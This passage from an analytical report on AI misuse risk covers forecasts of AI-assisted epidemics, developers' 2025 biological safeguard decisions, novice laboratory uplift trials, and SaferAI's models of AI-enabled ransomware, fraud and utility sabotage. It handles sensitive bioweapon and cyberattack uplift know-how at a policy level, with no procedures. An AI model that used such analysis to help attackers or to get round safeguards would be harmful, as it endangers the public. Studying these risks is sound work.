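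Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result and each other's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their answers were also much closer together, perhaps partly because they had seen each other's forecasts.

Parry and colleagues also asked for new forecasts conditional on the results of a future repeat of the trial. The median risk was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. A fivefold rise in laboratory success roughly doubled the forecast risk, whereas in 2025 a good score on a written test had raised it fivefold. The newer forecasts are probably the better guide, because the condition is closer to what an attacker would have to do and the forecasters had seen a real result. However, outsiders can't use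 them until someone runs another trial.

The forecasters did not expect large improvements soon. Their median prediction for novices with AI was 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. Given the experience with the virology test, there is little reason to rely on those dates.

### Whose forecasts to trust

The virologists, who know the most about this kind of work, made the least accurate predictions of the trial's result, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. This suggests that experts in the field may not be the most valid source of estimates, as participants in a risk-modelling workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) believed. Those participants regarded forecasting specialists as only a partial substitute. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but the groups ranked in the same order in more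 than three-quarters of the random resamples that Parry and colleagues drew from their data.

The researchers also looked separately at the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, ten of them superforecasters and none of them virologists. This group's median estimate of the epidemic risk was 0.18% before its members learned the trial's result and 0.10% afterward. Both figures are lower than those for the whole group, but the difference is small compared with the disagreement among the 15, whose middle half of estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%.

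No later survey has settled the question. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which draws on the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of AI experts, covers other outcomes, such as a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. The absence of an epidemic in 2028 would also be weak evidence, favouring 0.3% over 1.5% by a ratio of only 1.01 to 1 (99.7% against 98.5%).

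## Developers' 2025 biological threshold decisions and what outside analysts found

Developers faced the same gap between written tests and laboratory work in 2025, before Active Site's trial results were available. Between May and August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each announced that a new model might be able, or nearly able, to help people without special training obtain biological weapons. None claimed to have shown that its model could do this.

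### Anthropic and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic ties its safeguards to numbered AI Safety Levels. A model needs Level 3 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. It also needs Level 3 if Anthropic has not yet established that the model is far enough below that threshold, so the company can apply the stronger safeguards without finding that a model has reached it.

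In May 2025, Anthropic applied the new protections to Claude Opus 4, announcing that it had not determined whether the model required them and might remove them if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist: "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky." The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at Level 2.

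In the models' system card, Anthropic explains that most of its tests are "rule-out" tests. A low score shows that a model is below the threshold, but a high score does not show that it is above. Some tests also have a second, higher bar, and a model that clears it probably has crossed the threshold. The results for Opus 4 were mixed:

| Test | Anthropic's bar | Claude Opus 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
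| Planning trial, compared with the internet-only group | Up to 2.8 times is acceptable, 5 times is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| First long virology task (best of five attempts) | Below 50% rules the threshold out, above 80% points to a crossing | 83% |
| Second long virology task (best of five attempts) | Same | 72% |
| Questions on biological weapons answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
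| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above the bar |
| Four sets of general laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

Only the 83% result exceeded one of the higher bars. The Virology Capabilities Test score did little to distinguish Opus 4 from the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had also beaten the experts.

The planning trial was the only one of these tests that measured how much the model helped people, but its result is imprecise. Each group had 8 to 10 participants, and Anthropic reports each group's average to within plus or minus 13 points. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.8. The difference between 2.53 and 2.8 therefore means little, and Anthropic was right not to treat the result as a pass.

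The trial's upper bar has a different problem, which Ho and Berg (2025) of the research organisation Epoch AI describe in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. The bar was five times the control group's 25%, or 125%, so no model could have reached it if scores stop at 100%.

Anthropic did not publish the grading rubric. It also withheld some thresholds and results as too sensitive, though it shared the complete assessment with its outside testers. The most interesting omission for anyone estimating risk is the probabilistic model that Anthropic says it uses for its best estimates of how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift. The card's section on biological risks gives neither its inputs nor its output. Anthropic apparently had something close to the figure that outsiders try to produce, but it published a threshold decision instead.

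### OpenAI and ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI's framework classes a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI says in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it lacks definitive evidence that the model could do this, but treats it as High as a precaution. Its earlier models were already very close to the threshold, and it reasons that a series of small improvements can take a model across.

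Press coverage blurred the distinction between a precaution and a finding. Fortune (2025) reported that this was OpenAI's first product in the High category, and that the label meant the model could meaningfully help novices.

The published results for ChatGPT agent are as mixed as Anthropic's. It did no better than older models on 350 virology questions, although all of them beat the average human. It was the best model so far at finding errors in laboratory protocols but still scored below the median expert. Another test covered tacit knowledge, which people usually learn through practice or from colleagues because nobody has written it down. ChatGPT agent outscored about four in five experts with a PhD on that test but fell short of the score that experts reached by consensus.

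SecureBio tested a version of the agent without safeguards and found it roughly as good as OpenAI's earlier o3 model, but better at tasks that required combining many sources. It answered four of ten such questions correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Two of the tests went wrong because the agent began answering after a few seconds of reasoning instead of doing its usual long research, and its scores on them fell below o3's.

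OpenAI asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with the model without its safeguards. They expected it to give the most help to people who already had laboratory experience, such as graduate students. They found it still made mistakes that could waste months of a semi-experienced attacker's work and thousands of dollars.

Once OpenAI treats a model as High, its case for releasing the model depends on safeguards. The card reports that a first filter catches 96% of content about biology and a second catches 84% of the dangerous material in a deliberately difficult set. If both rates applied to the same conversations, the two filters together would stop about 80% of the dangerous material. Outsiders cannot turn these figures into a rate at which attackers get help, because OpenAI measured them on different sets, the model itself refuses many requests, and the company bans users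 it catches. OpenAI's safety group relied on an internal Safeguards Report, but the public has only a summary.

In August, OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same precautionary treatment, again without definitive evidence.

### Google and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) on 1 August. According to The Decoder, Google's review concluded that the model may have reached the "early warning alert threshold" for its first level of uplift with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That level concerns significant help to attackers with few resources. The alert threshold is meant to give warning before a model reaches the level, so crossing it does not mean the model has reached the level itself.

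Google's published tests were also harder to interpret. For the related Gemini 2.5 Pro, Ho and Berg counted five biological evaluations, four of which used closed questions that a computer could grade. They found no statement from Google, OpenAI or Meta of what score on a given test would indicate significant risk. Outsiders can examine Anthropic's thresholds, though those may be questionable.

All three announcements are difficult to use in a risk model. A company that cannot rule out that its model has crossed the threshold might put the probability at 5% or 60%, and the two would lead to very different risk estimates.

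### How outside analysts judged the tests

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), published five months before the release of Opus 4, reviewed the research and found little cause for alarm. Several of the researchers worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral. They examined four early studies of attack planning. The first tested students and had no comparison group. A study by the research organisation RAND with 45 participants and one by OpenAI with 100 found that AI gave no statistically significant advantage over the internet alone. In the fourth, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 but did not give enough detail to show whether it was significant.

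Peppin and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time posed no immediate risk. They argued that planning is only an early step, since an attacker also needs materials, skills and a laboratory. They found no study that connected better information to success in the later steps.

Their conclusion about planning soon became outdated. In Anthropic's planning trials, uplift was 1.53 with Sonnet 3.7 and higher with Opus 4. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) contrasts these results with a 2023 experiment of similar design, which had found no significant difference, and attributes the change to better models. The argument about the later steps was still valid, because Anthropic had again measured only plans.

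Ho and Berg reviewed the biological tests of eight developers in June 2025. Anthropic reported ten evaluations for Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg knew of none published by xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. A month later, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic.

About half of the tests were benchmarks. Ho and Berg think a low benchmark score suggests little danger, but a high one is ambiguous because benchmarks leave out so much of the real task. The companies often gave so little detail about the other tests that the reviewers had to take their word for the results. The reviewers note that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, since a worrying result brings extra restrictions.

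They concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that AI enables amateurs to make biological weapons. But they thought Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its safeguards, because the tests made the danger plausible. Peppin and colleagues had also found the evidence weak, but they questioned whether general-purpose models deserved so much attention. The two reviews differ mostly over what to do while the evidence is weak. Anthropic's rules favour caution, since they require stronger safeguards unless a model is clearly below the threshold.

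### Tacit knowledge as a barrier

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier and may create a false sense of security. They dispute the view, held by many sceptics, that written advice cannot replace tacit knowledge.

One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They use this case and past efforts to document laboratory work on viruses to identify elements of success that a language model can put into words. They then questioned three 2024 models, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and judged that they gave accurate guidance for producing live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They conclude that AI can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons.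 If they are right, the precautions developers took in 2025 came at least one generation of models too late.

But accurate instructions do not show that a beginner can follow them. The example of the bomb maker has a similar weakness, because one success does not show how many others tried and failed. Ho and Berg think that sceptics somewhat overstate the importance of manual skill, but that only physical trials can answer the objection.

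### The laboratory trials

In 2024, Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial in which eight people carried out basic biology protocols. Some had a version of Claude, while the others had only the internet. The company saw no sign of uplift, but everyone in both groups did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge matters less than many believe. The result could also mean that the tasks were too easy for AI to help much.

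*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States that used a somewhat harder task. Ten employees without laboratory experience had about three days to get bacteria to produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet.

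On the first attempt, three of the five participants with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would appear about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the comparison less clear. After a second attempt, four of the five with AI had succeeded. The paper reports a total of three successes in the group without AI but describes only two.

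The team's observations are more useful than its success rates. In preparatory sessions, instructions from a version of ChatGPT with sound and video often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model did not have this problem, but its answers were often long enough to slow people down.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports Active Site's much larger trial, the one whose result the forecasters had tried to predict. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that model parts of building a virus. The success rates were 5.2% with AI (four of 77 people) and 6.6% without it (five of 76).

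Participants with AI made somewhat more progress on intermediate steps. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have moderately reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. If AI had independently multiplied the chance of success on each of the three core tasks by 1.4, the share of participants completing all three would have been about 2.7 times as high, at 18%. Since that share did not rise, any real gain was probably smaller on the difficult tasks or went to people who failed another task.

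The result is evidence against the idea that good instructions are enough. In each group, more than nine in ten participants failed, even though the AI models were newer than the ones Brent and McKelvey tested. AI seems to help novices far more with work done on a computer. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study with eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

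### The precautions in hindsight

The models in Hong and colleagues' trial dated from about the same time as Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, so the result is directly relevant to the 2025 decisions. The two smaller studies used older models and had too few participants to be conclusive.

Even with 153 people, the trial could reliably detect only large effects. By a rough calculation, it had an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 6.6% to about 22%. The 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from about ten percentage points lower with AI to seven points higher. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably did not reach Righetti's laboratory threshold of ten points, although his trial would require participants to produce a complete virus.

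If Anthropic had had this result in May 2025, it could have made a much better argument that Opus 4 was below its threshold. The trial is a reason to worry less about models of that generation, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to be uncertain, because the company's only laboratory evidence at the time came from eight people doing basic tasks.

Caution can also be sensible when the danger later proves small, as long as its drawbacks are small compared with the harm it might prevent. Anthropic expected its new filters to add only moderate computing costs. Filters also burden legitimate users. In OpenAI's difficult test set, about a third of what the second filter flagged was not dangerous.

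A gain too small for the trial to detect could still matter for catastrophic risk. A trial would need more than 2,000 people in each group to detect a rise from 1%, Righetti's baseline for science graduates, to 2%. With the values from his chapter, that one-point rise would increase the annual probability of an epidemic from 0.16% to about 0.19%. A seven-point rise, the upper limit of the trial's interval, would increase it to about 0.38%. The trial's results are consistent both with no added risk and with more than double the risk.

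Beginners may also be the wrong group to study, because a trial with novices provides little evidence about people with more training. OpenAI's experts expected people with some laboratory experience to benefit most, and Chan and colleagues suggest that basic university training helps people ask better questions and spot mistakes. OpenAI's threat model includes experts who use AI to produce known biological agents.

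Ho and Berg had warned that laboratory trials could overstate or understate the risk. The organisers supply equipment that an attacker would have to obtain, which makes success look easier than it would be. But real attackers may be more determined than volunteers and keep trying for longer. Automation could also reduce the need for manual skill. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA correctly.

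Models have also improved since the trial. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card, reports a virology uplift trial with Claude Mythos Preview. Participants with the model averaged 0.68, against 0.27 for the control group. The ratio is about 2.5, almost the same as for Opus 4 a year earlier, although the two trials may not be comparable. But critical failures fell from an average of 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.3 with Mythos Preview. A laboratory trial with models from mid-2025 cannot show whether this improvement would help a beginner complete the physical work.

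## SaferAI's nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack

SaferAI used the long record of past cyberattacks to build nine models of cybercrime, sabotage and espionage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the yearly economic damage from each type of attack and how that damage would change if the attackers used AI.

The work grew out of the March 2025 pilot on malware, which linked one step of one attack to one benchmark. In that pilot, Murray and colleagues divided the experts into two groups, and each group reached its own view. Three experts in the first group estimated that criminals would have a 55–60% chance of success if AI could solve an exercise that had taken the fastest human team about four hours. Two in the second group estimated 33%. The first group thought that many criminals have little technical skill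 and would gain a lot from such an AI. The second thought that the exercises were isolated puzzles, while real malware work involves many connected problems. Both groups had read the same material, so the benchmark score did little to resolve their disagreement.

The December models cover whole attacks, and the experts had weeks to answer instead of fifteen minutes per exercise.

### The small-business ransomware scenario

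Each model starts with a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. For attackers, Murray and colleagues use a five-level scale from RAND, which runs from hobbyists to the most important operations of the most capable states. They looked for combinations that had been common in the past, seemed realistic and were likely to benefit from AI. Four cybersecurity experts helped them refine the list to nine.

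The scenario with the best evidence is ransomware against small businesses. A group of about ten people with roughly $1 million attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees and revenue of $10–50 million a year. The group breaks in through a web application, copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom averaging about $100,000.

The expected damage is the usual product of actors, attempts, probability of success and harm. To estimate the probability of success, the researchers split the attack into stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour. It has 14 broad categories, such as getting into a network or moving from one computer to another. A category counts as a stage only if failing at it would end the attack, so the attackers have to succeed at every stage:

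*P(success) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₂) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁)*

Here *s₁* means success at the first stage, and *P(s₂ | s₁)* is the probability of success at the second stage given success at the first. Attackers reach a stage only by getting through the earlier ones, so experts estimating its probability of success can assume that the earlier stages succeeded.

Small improvements compound when the stages' success probabilities are multiplied. An attack with five stages that each work 60% of the time succeeds 7.8% of the time. If AI raises each stage to 66%, the attack succeeds 12.5% of the time, a relative increase of about 60%.

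Murray and colleagues divided attacks into broad stages rather than using an attack tree, which maps the possible routes into one particular network. They rejected attack trees because networks differ, data on specific ones are scarce, and experts would have had to estimate too many numbers. Broad stages need fewer estimates, but each estimate is harder to make. For example, attackers may move between computers many times, and the expert has to give one probability for all of those moves. The model also treats each stage as a complete success or a complete failure, so it cannot represent a break-in that succeeds but leaves evidence behind.

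### Setting the baseline

The baseline values come from news reports, police and government agencies, and security companies. One expert reviewed each model, and the researchers usually accepted the suggested changes. The ransomware baseline has about 200 groups of this type. Its least reliable values are probably the chances of success, because attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet about attacks or never notice them.

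For the baseline, Murray and colleagues assume that any AI the attackers have cannot solve the easiest benchmark task in the study. Their reasons are that much of their data is two or three years old and that OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024. But 12.5% is about five tasks, and the easiest task in the study is the second easiest in Cybench. The baseline may therefore already include some help from AI, which would make the estimated uplift a little too small.

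### From benchmark scores to risk factors

The researchers considered more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks as risk indicators. They rejected most of them, often because the questions were multiple choice or another AI graded the answers. They kept Cybench, the set of hacking exercises from the pilot, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. They used BountyBench to help estimate the factors that involve breaking into systems in everyday use, and Cybench for the factors that involve cryptography or the creative use of tools. Neither benchmark measures how well AI can deceive an employee or negotiate a ransom.

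To use a benchmark in this way, the researchers rank its tasks by difficulty and assume that an AI that can solve one task can also solve all the easier ones. Real models don't always fit this pattern. The best BountyBench result at the time came from OpenAI's o3, which had found five of the flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47. The researchers add up these ranks, which gives 113, and then count how many tasks, starting from the easiest, have ranks that total no more than 113. The result is 14, because the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and adding 15 would exceed 113. The risk model therefore treats o3 as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder, although o3 had solved only two of those 14, plus three harder ones.

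The human experts gave estimates for only five tasks per benchmark, which makes the match even rougher. For BountyBench, the researchers represent the AI of the time by a task that they say ranks 13th but their own list puts 16th, which would make the AI in the human estimates slightly too capable. The Cybench setting makes the AI too weak. Judging by scores that Anthropic published, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve exercises of up to about 45 minutes, but the closest exercise the experts had rated takes 11 minutes.

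### The Bayesian network and the simulation

Murray and colleagues put all the factors into a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities in which arrows show what depends on what. Each quantity has a probability distribution that changes with the quantities pointing to it.

The two benchmarks are at the top of the network. Arrows lead from them to the number of groups, the number of attempts, the stages of the attack and the damage, and from there to the total. A user selects the hardest task that an AI can solve on each benchmark, which changes the distributions further down. If the score is uncertain, or different criminals use different models, the user can spread the probability over several tasks. The Monte Carlo simulation then works down from the benchmarks to the total.

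For quantities such as attempts per year, the simulation uses the PERT distribution, whose mean gives the most likely value four times the weight of either limit. Suppose an expert thinks that a group most likely makes 10 attempts a year, but could make anywhere from 4 to 40. The mean is (4 + 4 × 10 + 40)/6, or 14, which is higher than the most likely value because the range extends much further above it than below. In practice, experts give a range and say how confident they are in it, rather than stating the two limits, and the researchers fit a distribution to those answers.

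### What the human experts estimated

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for its Delphi study, and nine took part. They worked only on the small-business ransomware scenario, which has ten factors. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, one for each of five benchmark tasks per factor. An estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them, so each expert had to give 200 numbers per round, plus written reasons. After the first round, superforecasters led an online discussion, and the experts answered again. SaferAI estimates that a scenario costs about $10,000 and takes about eight weeks.

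The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100% and quantities such as the number of criminal groups have no fixed limit. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

On the number of groups, some experts said technical skill was not the main barrier to entering the business. The ransomware gang LockBit asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and a group also needs a reputation that victims take seriously. Others expected newcomers to operate without an established gang, especially in countries with weak law enforcement.

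AI could also let a group attempt more attacks by taking over much of the slow technical work, but the group might not want to attempt many more if that would draw attention to it.

Getting paid was among the most disputed stages. Some experts thought AI could find more valuable data to threaten victims with, or help criminals write persuasively in English. Others said payment depends mostly on company policy, and that professional negotiators would outmatch the AI. Many found it hard to infer anything about a ransom negotiation from a hacking exercise.

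Most of these disagreements are about how criminals and companies behave. Better capability evaluations, including developers' unpublished ones, would do little to resolve them. A developer's records of what criminals ask its models for might help more.

The researchers also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group average gave wider ranges, as they should if they accounted for the disagreement. The correlation averaged 0.38 (1 would be a perfect match), but it varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. One expert's estimate was only a third of the baseline value. Another gave the same answer for every task on a benchmark, although the tasks differed greatly in difficulty.

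### Replacing the experts with Claude

Repeating this for all nine scenarios would have taken far more of the experts' time, so for the other eight, Murray and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different kinds of cybersecurity specialist. Each simulated expert received the baseline value and a description of the benchmark task, worked through what solving the task would require, and gave an estimate with a range. A human expert then checked all the values for implausible ones. The researchers tried a second round, as in a normal Delphi study, but it hardly changed the quality of the estimates.

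SaferAI also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the nine humans. The simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but those of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage per attack were each 54% lower, the total would be a tenth as large. In some cases, the simulated and human estimates of the uplift in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten.

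Nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth. The human average may depend heavily on a few very high answers, because each expert supplies an equal share of the simulated runs. If eight experts expected AI to double the damage and one expected AI to multiply it by 100, the average multiplier would be about 13. The human results look somewhat like this, since their mean is above the middle half of the simulated values.

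The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the human experts did, but they were five versions of one model and probably shared many of the same errors. They were also less consistent than the humans, sometimes predicting less damage for a harder task than for an easier one, although the instructions said that an AI that could solve the harder task could solve the easier ones too.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues for simulated panels because they are cheap, fast enough to keep up with new threats, and easy to repeat and audit. But repeating a simulation does not reveal an error that all its members share. To find such an error, researchers need more scenarios with a human panel or a known outcome, and SaferAI has one human panel. Although SaferAI's is an outside estimate, it also gets most of its uplift figures from a developer's own product.

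### Results for the nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues compare the baseline with the best AI available in October 2025 and with a hypothetical AI that can solve all the tasks on both benchmarks.

| Attackers | Attack | Expected damage with the AI of October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amateur with up to $1,000 | Invoice fraud by email | Higher (largest increase) |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Data theft and extortion | Higher |
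| One to three people with about $10,000 | Stealing and selling passwords | Higher |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Overloading a company's online services | Higher |
| About ten professionals with about $1 million | Ransomware, small business | Higher |
| About ten professionals with about $1 million | Ransomware, large company | Lower |
| Leading state-level organisation | Sabotage of a mid-size power utility | Higher |
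| Leading state-level organisation | Sabotage of a major power utility | Higher |
| Top unit of a leading state | Espionage against a defence company | Lower |

The results chapter shows the size of these changes only in charts, mostly as multiples of the baseline, and its text gives no dollar totals. The error bars cover the middle 50% of the simulated values. A 90% interval, like the ones Righetti gives for epidemics, would be much wider.

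Uplift in seven of nine scenarios is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general, because the researchers had picked scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers. The count also depends mostly on the simulated experts.

The two decreases are also weak evidence that AI makes attackers less dangerous. In their written reasons, the simulated experts said that the AI of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline, which lowers the mean. The expert above gave a range of 4 to 40 attempts, with a mean of 14. If a simulated expert raised the most likely value from 10 to 11 but gave a range of 8 to 14, the mean would fall to (8 + 44 + 14)/6, or 11. AI would seem to reduce the number of attacks even though the simulated expert expected an increase. Murray and colleagues found the same effect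 in individual factors of three other scenarios, so the increases there may be too small.

Email fraud had the largest increase. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI could already write personalised emails and gather information about victims. That is plausible, but neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests these skills. The estimate therefore comes from Claude's existing knowledge of AI and fraud, and a new score on either benchmark would be a poor guide to how it should change.

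At the higher level of AI capability, the estimated damage rises again. For the attack on a major utility, according to the simulated experts, AI could not yet help much with sophisticated break-ins, but an AI able to solve every benchmark task probably could. The estimates also become more uncertain in nearly all the models.

The researchers use Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide each increase among the factors that produced it. In a model that multiplies its factors, each factor's share depends on the logarithm of its increase. In the invented extortion example from the introduction, damage tripled because the number of groups rose by a factor of 1.2, attempts by 2 and the probability of success by 1.25. Their shares are 17%, 63% and 20%.

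In SaferAI's models, no single factor mattered most in every scenario. Unlike in the invented example, the number of attempts per group was never the most important factor, because the simulated experts thought that infrastructure and the risk of arrest would limit it. Among the stages of an attack, AI helped most with getting in, running malicious code and causing the final damage, though this varied a lot between scenarios.

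The paired scenarios were meant to show whether AI lets attackers move to bigger targets. For ransomware, the researchers found no clear sign of this, but the large-company model is one of the two with a doubtful decrease. For power utilities, the number of attackers rose more for the large target, but the number of successful attacks rose more for the small one.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can still help with comparisons, such as deciding which risks to deal with first. These comparisons also need care, because the problem with narrow ranges affects some scenarios more than others. The nine results do not add up to a figure for all cybercrime, since each scenario covers only a narrow type of attack.

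As in the pilot, all the figures assume that attackers have full use of the AI. The researchers defend this by noting that people can still get around the best models' safeguards. They suggest adding a factor for access as safeguards improve. For example, if AI would triple the damage from a type of attack, but only a quarter of the attackers could get the help they wanted, the damage would rise by half.

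### Asking for the total directly

When SaferAI presented its models online, one critic doubted that splitting the problem into steps was worthwhile. He thought cybersecurity experts would give better estimates if someone described a new AI model to them in detail and asked how much damage to expect, because they could then use everything they knew about it. He did not find Claude Mythos Preview's benchmark scores, for example, very informative about its likely effect.

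SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and cited the older studies that support splitting an estimate into parts. It also wants the models to help defenders decide what to work on, which a single total cannot do. Experts could explain what they thought drove the total, but SaferAI argued that an explicit model makes it easier to see where they disagree.

The critic's main concern was what the steps leave out. If attacks become very profitable, more people will attempt them. If losses grow, companies will spend more on defence, and governments may step in. The easiest targets may already have been hit, and defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own software. An expert who estimates the total can account for all of this, at least roughly, but SaferAI's models treat the factors as independent and keep defences constant.

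The extortion example shows how much this could matter. At baseline, 100 attempts a year with a 4% chance of success cause $20 million in damage. If AI doubles the chance of success and nothing else changes, the damage rises to $40 million. If the higher profits also double the number of attempts, it rises to $80 million. If companies then improve their defences until the chance of success is back at 4%, the damage falls back to $40 million. A model that holds defences fixed and treats the factors as independent could match this last figure only by coincidence.

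SaferAI agreed that these effects exist and said the biggest drawback of its models is probably that they are static. Statisticians can link the factors with copulas, functions that describe how quantities vary together. But experts would also have to estimate the strength of each link, and SaferAI was not sure that the gain would outweigh the added error. It was also not convinced that experts asked to estimate a total would handle these effects any better.

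SaferAI had also argued for narrow questions on the grounds that experts reach a consensus on them more easily. The critic considered this a bad reason to ask narrow questions. In the critic's view, if experts agree on every step but not on the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and the organisers have hidden that disagreement by choosing the model. SaferAI answered that experts who give different totals may be imagining different attacks, and that narrow questions make it more likely that they are all estimating the same thing.

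The critic has the stronger case on accuracy, at least for cybercrime, where attackers and defenders react to each other within months. SaferAI's approach is better for finding out why two estimates differ. But direct estimates are not reliable either. The fivefold rise in epidemic risk that experts predicted in the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey did not appear in a later survey of a new group. SaferAI's experts also made conditional estimates, about AI that could solve harder tasks than any model at the time, so their answers may have the same weakness.

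SaferAI would like to ask for both kinds of estimate and check the detailed models against the totals, but it had not had the time or money. It had also not yet compared its results with data on real incidents. Murray and colleagues explain in their methodology that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage but yearly losses show no effect, the modellers know they have to review it. Such a check is harder for a scenario as specific as this one, because published loss figures rarely separate victims by size and attackers by skill.

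### Other indicators and biological risk

SaferAI considers the current risk models' reliance on two benchmarks their main limitation. It is working to add other evidence, including tests in simulated computer networks, records of what AI models do during evaluations, and databases of real incidents. This evidence could help estimate factors that hacking exercises do not measure, such as whether more groups are entering the ransomware business.

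SaferAI is also applying the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explains that this will be harder because biological attacks have no equivalent to the decades of incident reports and lists of known flaws that cybersecurity experts can draw on. Experts therefore have to reason about events that have not happened. The paper recommends including specialists in biological weapons and biodefence as well as biosecurity experts, and training them to judge their own uncertainty. SaferAI managed to recruit nine experts for a common type of cybercrime, and the pool of people who know both AI and biological weapons is probably smaller.

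## GovAI's estimate of damage from AI-enabled computer worms

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates, for GovAI, the damage such worms could cause. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to the next without further work by the attacker. Worm attacks are rarer than the attacks on single organisations in most of SaferAI's scenarios, but they can hit hundreds of thousands of computers within hours. The estimate covers only economic losses from worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data on many machines.

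### Two attacks in 2017

Halstead and Righetti use two worms from 2017 as precedents. In May, North Korea released WannaCry, which infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours and demanded ransoms. In June, Russia released NotPetya against Ukraine, but it also spread to the networks of foreign companies with Ukrainian offices, such as the shipping firm Maersk. WannaCry caused an estimated $1 billion in damage and NotPetya $10 billion, which may make them the costliest cyberattacks ever.

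The NotPetya figure is the better supported of the two. In the only academic study that Halstead and Righetti found, Crosignani and colleagues added up $1.8 billion in losses at eight firms outside Ukraine. They then compared companies further down those firms' supply chains with similar companies that the attack had not affected, and found another $7.3 billion in lost revenue. The total could be too high, because competitors may have picked up some of the lost sales, or too low, because it leaves out Ukraine, where about three-quarters of the infections occurred. A second method gives only $2.6 billion worldwide, but Halstead and Righetti trust it less. It starts from the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that the attack cost 0.5% of the country's GDP, and the head of Ukraine's cyber police had called such figures "rather arbitrary calculations".

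GovAI estimates that WannaCry cost about $1 billion in total, scaling up from the £6 million it cost English hospitals. If each infection had cost as much as a NotPetya infection, the total would be about $4 billion, which GovAI treats as an upper limit.

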